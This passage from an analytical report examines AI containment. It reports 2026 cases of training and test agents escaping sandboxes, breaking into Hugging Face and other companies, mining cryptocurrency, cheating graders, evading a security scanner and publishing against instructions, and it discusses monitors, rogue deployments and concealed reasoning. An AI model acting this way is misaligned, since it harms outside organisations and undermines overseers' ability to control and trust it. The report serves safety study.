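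### What deleting a memory can fix

People who think the boundary still holds can accept all these results and still argue that stored text is much easier to control than weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that someone can delete a stored document that causes harm, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. A developer can restore an old checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but that also discards everything else the newer one learned. Deleting a memory is more selective. If the old function returns to the in-house library, the programmer can delete CodeBot's note about it and keep the rest.

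OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* says that users can turn memory off or start a temporary chat that neither uses nor updates it. A bad saved memory usually affects only one person. "Your memories are only visible to you," Samir Ahmed, who led OpenAI's personalization team, said in Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). The flattering version of GPT-4o, by contrast, went out to a service with about 500 million weekly users.

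Each of these advantages has limits. ChatGPT shows users a summary of what dreaming has produced, but according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, OpenAI admits that users can't see all of it. Memory also doesn't always belong to one person. An assistant in a medical practice serves many patients, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe how one patient's records could end up in a reply to another with the same illness.

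Even a complete list of memories might not help, because a harmful memory can look innocent. The programmer Simon Willison complained on his blog that he didn't want his fondness for dogs in pelican costumes to affect his work. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested a more serious version of this problem in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. In one of their 105 scenarios, an agent merging a large product catalog has a stored memory that its user skims novels. A user reading the list would have no reason to delete this irrelevant memory, but it can lead the agent to choose a "quick" check of the data over a "comprehensive" one.

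Across eight models, irrelevant memories of this kind shifted 38 to 83% of the important settings to worse values, compared with 5 to 12% for neutral memories. These figures are a worst case because the researchers repeatedly revised the scenarios to make the effect as strong as possible. When they paired each scenario with memories written for a different one, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

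Neither instructions to ignore such memories nor relevance filters fully solved the problem. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests agents on a mixture of harmless and misleading memories, also found fixed safety instructions insufficient.

Software may be better than users at spotting dangerous memories. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks what an agent has retrieved from memory before the agent answers. It caught 97% of the violations in the medical practice and 98% at the registrar, though judging by its scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. Because the memory is separate text, a developer could have the agent answer without it whenever the monitor gives a warning. This option supports the view that stored memory is safer than learning through weights.

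The skeptics are right that the tested weights stay frozen, and in that sense users get the same model that was tested. But its behavior can still depend on what is in its memory. Testing GPT-4o Mini with an empty memory would substantially understate how often it wrongly agrees with a user whose profile it has, though leaving out the profile would make little difference for Claude Opus 4.6. Testers can load sample profiles before a test, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, but they can't load the memories that each user will accumulate over the following year.

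## Whether training and testing are sealed off from the world

Containment concerns the months before release, when developers train a model and test what it can do. In 2026, several developers disclosed that models had broken into other people's systems during training or testing. It is hard to tell whether the models got out because of fixable errors or because capable models can get through any sandbox that developers are likely to build.

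### What an agent practices in

An RL environment for a chatbot can be little more than a question and a way to grade the answer, but an agent needs a working computer. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes the environments behind ROME, an open model that writes software and operates tools. Each programming task comes with a description, the complete source files, a set of tests, and instructions for recreating the same computer setup for every attempt. Before the team accepted a task, an AI agent ran a known solution to confirm the task was solvable, and a separate model looked for ways to pass the tests without doing the work.

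During an attempt, the model issues a command, the environment carries it out and returns the result, and this continues until a scoring program grades the outcome. An engineer who worked on training Cursor's Composer told Sequoia Capital that each practice attempt imitates a whole session with the coding agent, which might take 50 such turns. ROME's developers can run tens of thousands of environments at once. Each attempt has its own sandbox, so an agent that crashes or deletes its files doesn't disturb the others, and each sandbox has its own rules about network access.

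Those rules determine how much contact a model has with the world. At one extreme everything is simulated, as in the imitation web shops where stronger models produced some of ROME's training examples. A less isolated environment gives the model copies of real material, such as web pages or software packages, stored on the developer's own network. At the other extreme the model uses the live web. WebGPT already did so, but it could do little more than search, follow links and quote pages, whereas a coding agent also has a command line.

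Before July 2026, OpenAI used much of this range within a single research environment. According to OpenAI's technical report on that month's incident, training and testing both ran in isolated containers with a command line, a browser and a way to install software. The company set network access separately, and it varied by task. Some tasks allowed no internet or tools. In others, the agent could install packages from OpenAI's internal copies or reach web content through a centrally controlled cache.

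Developers have reasons to allow some contact with the outside world. Many programming tasks require installing software, and a model that recognizes a fake environment may behave differently in it, as Cursor found. OpenAI says its old rules balanced security and usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

There seems to be no public figure for the share of RL environments that connect to live systems, though the interviews by Barber and Denain suggest that environments usually use copies. Even a published count could mislead if it relied on how environments were designed. In the spring of 2026, many of OpenAI's environments were designed to have no internet access, but agents reached the internet from some of them anyway.

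### Leaks during training in May and June

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes RL runs that began in May and June for several research models the company did not plan to release. OpenAI had disabled internet access and communication between agents in many of the environments.

On May 8 an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online documents the agent could not open. The agent kept searching for a solution and tried to reach the internet but failed. Four days later, an agent in another run needed a missing file and left a message asking other agents for it. Other agents found such messages and began leaving their own. By May 26, some agents had obtained internet access that OpenAI had not given them.

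On the same day, agents that did have limited web access misused it. They found six login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had accidentally exposed online. The agents used them to create a repository on the site. This resembles the CodeBot example, though CodeBot found a working password in its practice task rather than on the web. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this episode to the larger attack in July.

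In late May, an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and unauthorized internet access. The leaders who handled the later security response did not know how significant these findings were. On June 26, agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator control of a service inside OpenAI's research network. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it failed.

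Investigators then discovered the compromise, blocked the route they knew about and rebuilt the service. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and shortly after midnight on July 8, agents were on the internet again.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Some of the agents ran on GPT‑5.6 Sol, but an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent caused most of the damage.

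Between July 10 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran their own code on dozens of servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to parts of the infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

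On July 19, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network prompted an investigation, which linked the agents to Hugging Face a day later. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which it does not name.

Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examined the agents' behavior in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 were a small minority, at most about 6% if "tens of thousands"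 means at least 20,000. But among 533 agents active in the exchange during the main phase of the attack, over 90% quickly took part, even though they recognized in their written reasoning that this was outside their task. OpenAI also quotes a few agents that refused.

The two accounts differ somewhat on the agents' purpose. OpenAI's technical report describes an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it. The difference matters for prevention because keeping answers off the web would help only against agents looking for solutions.

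Wijk and colleagues' investigation was brief, with six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". Their data missed a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues write that no undisclosed redaction was important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's own report, and the leaks during training were outside their scope. The count of 1,200 is therefore fairly well supported, but it covers only the July tests, and the account of May and June relies on OpenAI's own statements.

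### When training rewards going out of bounds

The attack on Hugging Face took place during a test, and testing a model does not change its weights. But Willison (2026) suspected in early August that the training of a new model explained the attack. OpenAI's reports later that month largely support this. The company reviewed old training records and found that agents increasingly probed beyond the limits of their environments during one of the runs that produced the internal research model. The frequency of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

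Some of this behavior earned rewards. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator control of its computer, changed the time and received a positive reward. In both cases, training then made similar behavior more likely.

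Broken tasks are probably so harmful because RL rewards rare successes strongly, and any success on a broken task comes from working around it. Suppose CodeBot makes eight attempts at a repair that is impossible by legitimate means. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so training changes nothing. If one attempt finds the answer outside the sandbox and scores 1, the average is 0.125, and that attempt is 0.875 above it. In the ordinary bug repair described earlier, three of eight attempts passed, so each success was only 0.625 above average.

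Many ExploitGym tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Contact with the outside world probably helped shape this model's weights. OpenAI writes that most of the cheating it found involved looking up answers on public websites or in the history of a program's code. It also lists unauthorized internet access among the habits that developed during training. However, the two rewarded cases it describes in detail took place on its own systems. Because OpenAI does not say what share of the model's rewards depended on outside contact, nobody outside the company can tell how large the effect was.

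To test directly whether flawed environments lead to later misconduct, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real RL environments that allowed cheating (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. It had misbehaved less before this training. This is good evidence that flawed environments can produce such behavior, though the researchers concentrated flaws that would normally be spread thinly across many environments.

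In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its RL environments for about a month because its staff were building them faster than they could check them. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and opportunities to cheat, and it returned them to use only after fixing them.

### What OpenAI changed and what has resumed

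After the attack, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers for any work that involved executing code or using tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, also reports that the company paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI separately shut down the internal research model.

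OpenAI's new rules forbid high-risk work from reaching the internet, even indirectly, and require it to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. Other research can fetch live web pages only with case-by-case approval.

OpenAI also requires monitoring of all RL and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol use tools. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. According to OpenAI, the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is an easier test than a new kind of incident would be, because OpenAI already knew what behavior to look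 for.

The company is also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the CodeBot example, an attempt that correctly reported the repair as impossible could then receive at least as much reward as one that found the answer outside.

On August 26, some of OpenAI's research was slowly resuming, some still needed security upgrades, and its largest planned RL run remained on hold. Judging by its later model releases, OpenAI has almost certainly resumed much of its training, but the releases don't show whether the largest run has started.

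Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic but said that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Both companies have made some preventative changes, including the tighter network restrictions. But monitoring that alerts a person within half an hour mainly limits damage after it has begun.

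### Connections left open at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported on July 30 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic added a fourth incident on September 9. Irregular, the company behind the self-modification experiments described earlier, had built the test environments.

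In all four incidents, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so the model did not need to break out of anything to get online.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It then used credentials stolen from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to break in further.
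- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. By September, it no longer took their stated beliefs at face value. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says the models reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the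 attack in most reruns.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The UK AI Security Institute reported a different case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test where it had deliberately been given access.

To look for other cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from RL environments. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is the best available evidence that serious breakouts are rare in training, but Anthropic was examining itself, partly with its own model. An earlier search of 141,006 test runs had missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. METR has agreed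 to investigate the incidents independently.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and built a tool that blocks attempts to escape. By August 31 most of its RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were waiting for manual review or a better version of the tool.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September.

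### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The Alibaba-affiliated team that developed ROME had a similar problem during training, months before the incidents at OpenAI. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a configuration error, but the violations recurred across several runs and coincided with the agent using tools and running code.

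*Let It Flow* reports that an AI agent opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer and used the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the case to wider attention in March.

The team writes that the tasks neither requested nor required this behavior. That makes it harder to explain than the cases at OpenAI, where going out of bounds helped agents complete tasks. The team attributes it to side effects of RL, but does not say how many incidents there were or show that any earned a reward. The evidence that the agent acted outside its task is fairly strong, because network alerts match the model's own logs, but the evidence about why it did so is weak.

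This case also shows that a written description of a sandbox can't fully establish how well it works in practice. The same report describes a system that restricts each sandbox's network access and contains the damage when an agent misbehaves, but the first warning came from a firewall outside that system.

### Broken boundary or temporary one

The cases differ in ways that affect what they prove:

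| Case | Stage | Intended access | How the model got outside | First sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May and June 2026 | mostly training | varied; none for many tasks | mostly by getting past controls | a team inside OpenAI noticed |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | testing | no open internet | by getting past controls | Hugging Face found an intrusion |
| Anthropic, four incidents | testing | none | through a connection left open by mistake | Anthropic searched old transcripts |
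| UK AI Security Institute | testing | live internet | no barrier to cross | the institute reported it |
| ROME | training | restricted | through an unauthorized connection | a firewall raised alerts |

People who doubt that the boundary has dissolved can read most of these cases as breaches of a boundary that still exists. OpenAI called the internet access it discovered "disallowed," which means it had a rule against it. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted valuable training to repair their sandboxes, a strong sign that they still consider containment part of training. A simple check before each test that the connection is closed would prevent incidents like Anthropic's. Anthropic's search also suggests that serious cases are a tiny fraction of its models' work.

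The opposing reading is that containment lasts only until models can defeat it. The strongest evidence is OpenAI's July incident, in which its agents found previously unknown flaws and regained internet access about two days after OpenAI rebuilt the service they had compromised. The incident makes Jenner's 2022 doubt that anyone could securely sandbox a powerful system look more justified than it did at the time.

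But the rebuilt service was not a fair test of what a careful developer can do, because the people who repaired it did not understand that agents had been communicating or reaching the internet. They mainly closed the one route they had found. OpenAI has since removed the service from that environment. Still, the incident shows that a developer can no longer assume that models will be unable to find and exploit a weakness it has overlooked.

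A company that makes the same number of configuration mistakes every year will also see worse accidents as its models improve. Mythos 5 needed no special skill to reach the internet, but a weaker model with the same open connection would probably have done less harm. Stronger models can undermine the backup measures as well. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

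On present evidence, developers probably design training so that models do most of their practice in sandboxes. But training and testing had effects outside the sandbox at several developers within a year. At OpenAI and in the ROME project, this happened during training, while the weights were still changing.

Other developers have reported no incidents, but that is only weak evidence that their sandboxes held. Anthropic found its January incident in August, in searches it began only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic's July report covered three organizations, and the two it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. A developer that has not reviewed its old transcripts may not know whether its models have stayed inside their sandboxes.

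## Use inside AI companies before release

A sandbox protects the outside world only while a model stays in it. When a company's staff start using an unreleased model for real work, they deliberately connect it to important code, computers and accounts. Even if the model is no longer being trained and its training took place entirely inside a sandbox, its mistakes now have real consequences, as when CodeBot put a flaw into its developer's billing system in March.

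### Who gets a model before the public

Staff at the company that built a model are often its first users. Google's programmers were already using Gemini 4 Carbon when the company announced it on October 28, 2026. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) quotes Varun Mohan, who heads Google's coding tool Antigravity, as writing that colleagues enjoyed using the model on "their hardest tasks". Google added that its teams had seen Carbon run for days. Such long runs are valuable but hard to supervise, because a person who checks the result may find a mistake that the agent made days earlier and has been building on ever since.

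Developers may next give selected customers access to a model. Google first offered Carbon to chosen cybersecurity defenders through its Fairwind program, so that a model good at finding security flaws would help defenders before attackers could use it. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of organizations with priority. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* reports more than 650 partners, though Google may not have offered Carbon to all of them.

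Google also wanted feedback from these partners to adjust the model's guardrails. On November 10, its chief AI architect, Kavukcuoglu (2026), announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use it too. The previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, went to selected partners on September 30 and to a wider public on October 13. Both times, the partners got access 13 days earlier.

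These partners are outside the company, so their access is a limited release rather than internal use. A safeguard that Google adds between this release and the general one does not cover the partners' early use. Early access is most informative if Google changes only the guardrails during it, because the partners are then using the same weights that everyone else will get.

Other models never reach customers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI had no plans to release the research models whose agents got onto the internet during training in May. A check at release offers no protection against models that are never released.

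### The model that OpenAI paused

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart, given *n* points on a flat surface. For example, the 100 points in a 10-by-10 grid with unit spacing form 180 pairs. Paul Erdős conjectured that as *n* increases, the largest possible number of pairs grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n* above 1, even *n* to the power 1.001. The model showed that some arrangements have more pairs than this limit allows.

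*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on July 20, describes a model the company had designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored access to it. Previous models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. The tests OpenAI had run before internal use had not covered such behavior.

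One failure occurred during an internal test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results on the public website GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access and then published its method.

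OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, the first with 3,030 steps and the last with 2,890. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leak did little harm and helped other people's research, but OpenAI could not undo it, and could not have done so if the leak had contained a password or a customer's records.

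In another case, the model tried to retrieve private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it looked for a way around the scanner and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time is not enough for an agent that works for hours or days. For instance, reading a customer list, writing an email and attaching a file are each ordinary actions, but together they can send the list to a stranger.

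OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into new tests. It also trained the model further, partly because its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. A new monitor follows each session as a whole and can pause it and alert the user. The user, who wants the task finished, then decides whether to continue. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This may also improve safety, since people who see many false alarms tend to start dismissing them.

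Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be of low severity. One was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out, but that was mainly luck, so "low severity" may understate the action's seriousness.

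Limited internal access resumed several weeks before the July post, and OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since. This is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI took a week that same month to discover that agents in one of its tests had attacked Hugging Face. It could also have missed a serious failure in internal use.

### A useful trial or an early deployment

OpenAI presents the episode as a success for gradual deployment. Its argument is that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a company should start with limited access, watch closely and be ready to stop. The episode supports this argument fairly well. Internal use revealed failures that the earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI could withdraw the model at once because no customers depended on it. If OpenAI had released the model straight after those tests, many more people would have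 encountered the same failures.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, praised the pause and OpenAI's candor but objected to the model's return. He argues that the new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts to get around restrictions and do little to reduce its inclination to try, and that a company would permanently lock out an employee who behaved this way. He accepts monitoring as a backup for a model that already seems trustworthy, but not as the main defense against one that doesn't. He also quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who thought it a good sign that the company had withdrawn a popular system even though this somewhat slowed its own progress.

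It matters whether OpenAI improved the model or mainly the monitor. Suppose a model makes 100 serious attempts a month to get around restrictions, and a monitor stops 80 of them. One company retrains the model until it makes only 10 attempts, and the same monitor stops 8. Another company leaves the model alone and improves the monitor until it stops 98 of the 100 attempts. Both companies now have two failures a month. But if models find a new trick that halves the share of attempts each monitor stops, the first company will have 6 failures a month and the second will have 51.

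OpenAI did some of both. It reports that training the model to remember instructions helped the model behave better over longer tasks, which is more than Mowshowitz credits the company with. But it did not publish how often the retrained model still attempts such things, so outsiders cannot tell which of the two hypothetical companies it more closely resembles.

The word "limited" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the number of people using a model or to what the model can access. Three engineers with an agent that can edit the company's training code may pose more risk than 3,000 employees with a chatbot that can only answer questions.

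### How much work models do, and how early

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, though four years earlier it could hardly produce one coherent line. Staff also use models that are already on sale, so his claim does not show how much of the code comes from unreleased ones.

AI may also write a large share of the code without doing a large share of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a frontier model into engineering and research, and engineering includes setting up infrastructure and overseeing training as well as writing code. If writing code took 40% of the time on a project and AI reduced that to nothing, the project would still take 60% as long as before, making it about 1.7 times as fast.

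Better evidence comes from METR, which obtained nonpublic information about how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI internally. It published the results in May 2026 in its first *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes. At the time, agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies. They completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program or making code run faster. They were much weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgment, so they probably contributed more to the companies' engineering than to their decisions about what to research.

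Public dates give only minimum periods of internal use. Google's staff had Carbon before October 28, so they used it for more than 13 days before its general release. OpenAI had its long-running model by about May and still restricted it to internal use on July 20, a period of at least two months, including the pause. Two models are too few to show what is typical, and OpenAI's may be unusual because its problems delayed wider access.

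### Whether the weights change during internal use

OpenAI says it trained the long-running model between pausing internal use and resuming it, so employees who used the model both before and after the pause almost certainly used different weights. This is an internal version of the slow route from conversations to weights. OpenAI does not describe the model learning while employees were working with it.

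In its July post, OpenAI did not disclose how many people used the model, exactly when it paused and restored access, or whether employees received other new checkpoints during that period. The last omission matters most for the frozen-weights claim, because if a company replaces an internal model every morning, a week without incidents is only one day's experience with each of seven models.

Outsiders cannot independently check whether a model's weights change while only employees can use it, because the methods researchers use to detect changes in commercial models require sending the models questions. Companies also have weaker commercial reasons to keep weights fixed in internal models. It is therefore much safer to assume that weights are frozen in released models than in internal ones.

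Internal use of a model can also affect the weights of later models, even if the model in use is frozen. When CodeBot rewrote part of its own training code, any mistake it made could have affected every model the company later trained with that code. If each new model improves the tools used to build the next, progress could also become too fast for people to check.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

To slow that process, Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026, that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work intended to make later models more capable. The company may lengthen the wait over time, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei says that AI cannot yet build its own successors without human intervention and understanding, but may be able to soon.

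The wait adds a fixed delay to every cycle, so it matters more as development gets faster. If a company needs ten weeks to develop a new model with the help of the previous one, a two-week wait lengthens the cycle by 20%. If it needs only two weeks, the wait doubles the cycle. When each model helps build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, however fast development becomes. A 60-day wait would allow at most six, and a 90-day wait four.

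In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes speed limits as part of legislation that would also cover internal use, and suggests starting with waits of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter as long. BNN Bloomberg sees the gap as a sign of pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates the effects with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*:

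| Length of wait | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, assumptions Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposed rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could immediately use a series of slightly better models. Eight successive improvements of 9% would nearly double whatever the rule measured.

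The wait also doesn't restrict other internal work, so it would not have stopped CodeBot from rewriting the billing system in mid-March. It would have kept CodeBot away from its own training code for two weeks, until about the end of March, but the developer's safety tests did not begin until April. A delay like this helps people find problems only if they use the time to look for them.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

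Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that some people inside and outside the companies have discussed reserving future frontier models for internal use. The sources are anonymous and describe models that outsiders cannot examine, so their account is better evidence of what employees fear than of what the models can do.

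Keeping a model inside the company would prevent criminals from using it through an ordinary customer account. It would do little to prevent theft, misuse by employees, or a model acting against instructions. It would also reduce outside scrutiny, because customers would not find faults and independent researchers could not run their own tests. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

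METR's *Frontier Risk Report* shows that some outside scrutiny is possible without a release. METR had access to the four companies' most capable internal models and to information about internal use. It asked what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. For the second question, it relied mainly on real incidents, including some the companies had reported to it privately, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations.

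METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain lasting power.

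Outside testers have also found gaps in the monitoring of internal agents. Still, METR thought monitoring was likely to work at the time, because the most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. This advantage may not last. Some of the people who spoke to Mills said the most advanced internal models now sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

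For risks from models that act against their developers' intentions, METR considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of one model when it goes on sale. Regular assessments suit internal use because inspectors who visit every few months can examine whatever models the staff are using, including those with no release date. But the results soon go out of date. The first report covered February and March 2026, and METR expected agents to become substantially more capable of sustaining a rogue deployment within months.

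## What testing before release still tells us

A test at release can be useful even if it comes too late to prevent some of the harm. If CodeBot rewrote its developer's billing system in March, the April tests could not protect that system, but they could guide the repairs. If the testers find that CodeBot often leaves passwords readable in its code, the engineers know to look for them in everything it wrote for them earlier.

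Testing can also cause harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A test with reduced safeguards needs strong containment before anyone knows how capable the model is.

If the weights change after release, the report eventually describes a model that nobody uses anymore.

### How results expire

In his post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez compares current testing to a driving test in which an examiner watches the car for an hour and grants a license. A model that keeps learning after the test is like a car that no longer has the engine it passed with. Barez describes three ways CodeBot could change in this way over six months of learning from its users, none of which requires an attacker.

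- **Capability drift.** Security researchers discuss software flaws with CodeBot for legitimate reasons. It learns from them and becomes better at exploiting flaws than it was when the testers examined it.
- **Weaker refusals.** This is the gradual loss of refusals described earlier. Suppose 1,000 users object to refusals in a month and 980 of them have good reasons. If CodeBot learns to give in, all 1,000 are satisfied, including the 20 it should have refused, so a score based on satisfaction counts no failures.
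- **Recognizing tests.** CodeBot learns that formal wording and systematic questions usually come from testers, and it behaves more cautiously when it encounters them.

Testing CodeBot again would reveal new hacking skills or weaker refusals, unless it had also learned to recognize tests. A frozen model could recognize tests from the start, much as Composer can sometimes detect a fake environment, so this is a problem for all testing. Online learning could make it worse.

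The three scenarios are thought experiments, and the evidence for them is uneven. Weaker refusals are the most plausible. GPT-4o's flattery and the refusal lost in Irregular's experiments give this scenario some support, though neither involved continuous learning from live users. Capability drift is harder to judge because a frontier model may have little to learn about hacking from most of its users.

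### Up to 67 checkpoints in two weeks

The more often a developer updates a model, the sooner a test report on it goes out of date. If an outside institute needs 14 days to test a model that its developer updates every five hours, as Cursor did with Composer, the developer could release up to 67 new checkpoints before the institute finishes. The number would be lower if some checkpoints failed the developer's own tests.

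The results would still be useful after the first update, because successive checkpoints are usually similar. Barez says such a test has a "half-life". If each update has a 1% chance of changing CodeBot's answer to any given test question, about 51% of the answers will have stayed the same through 67 updates. If the chance is 0.1%, about 94% will have. A two-week-old report could therefore be nearly current or half obsolete, and a tester would have to measure the rate of change to know which.

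A company can run its own tests much faster than an outside institute can, but those tests may measure different things. The checks Cursor has described test for declines in quality. A checkpoint that had become better at writing exploits for security flaws might pass these checks easily, and could even score higher on a test of programming skill. To detect the changes that worry Barez, the company would also have to test for dangerous abilities and weaker refusals in every cycle.

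### When the product differs from the tested system

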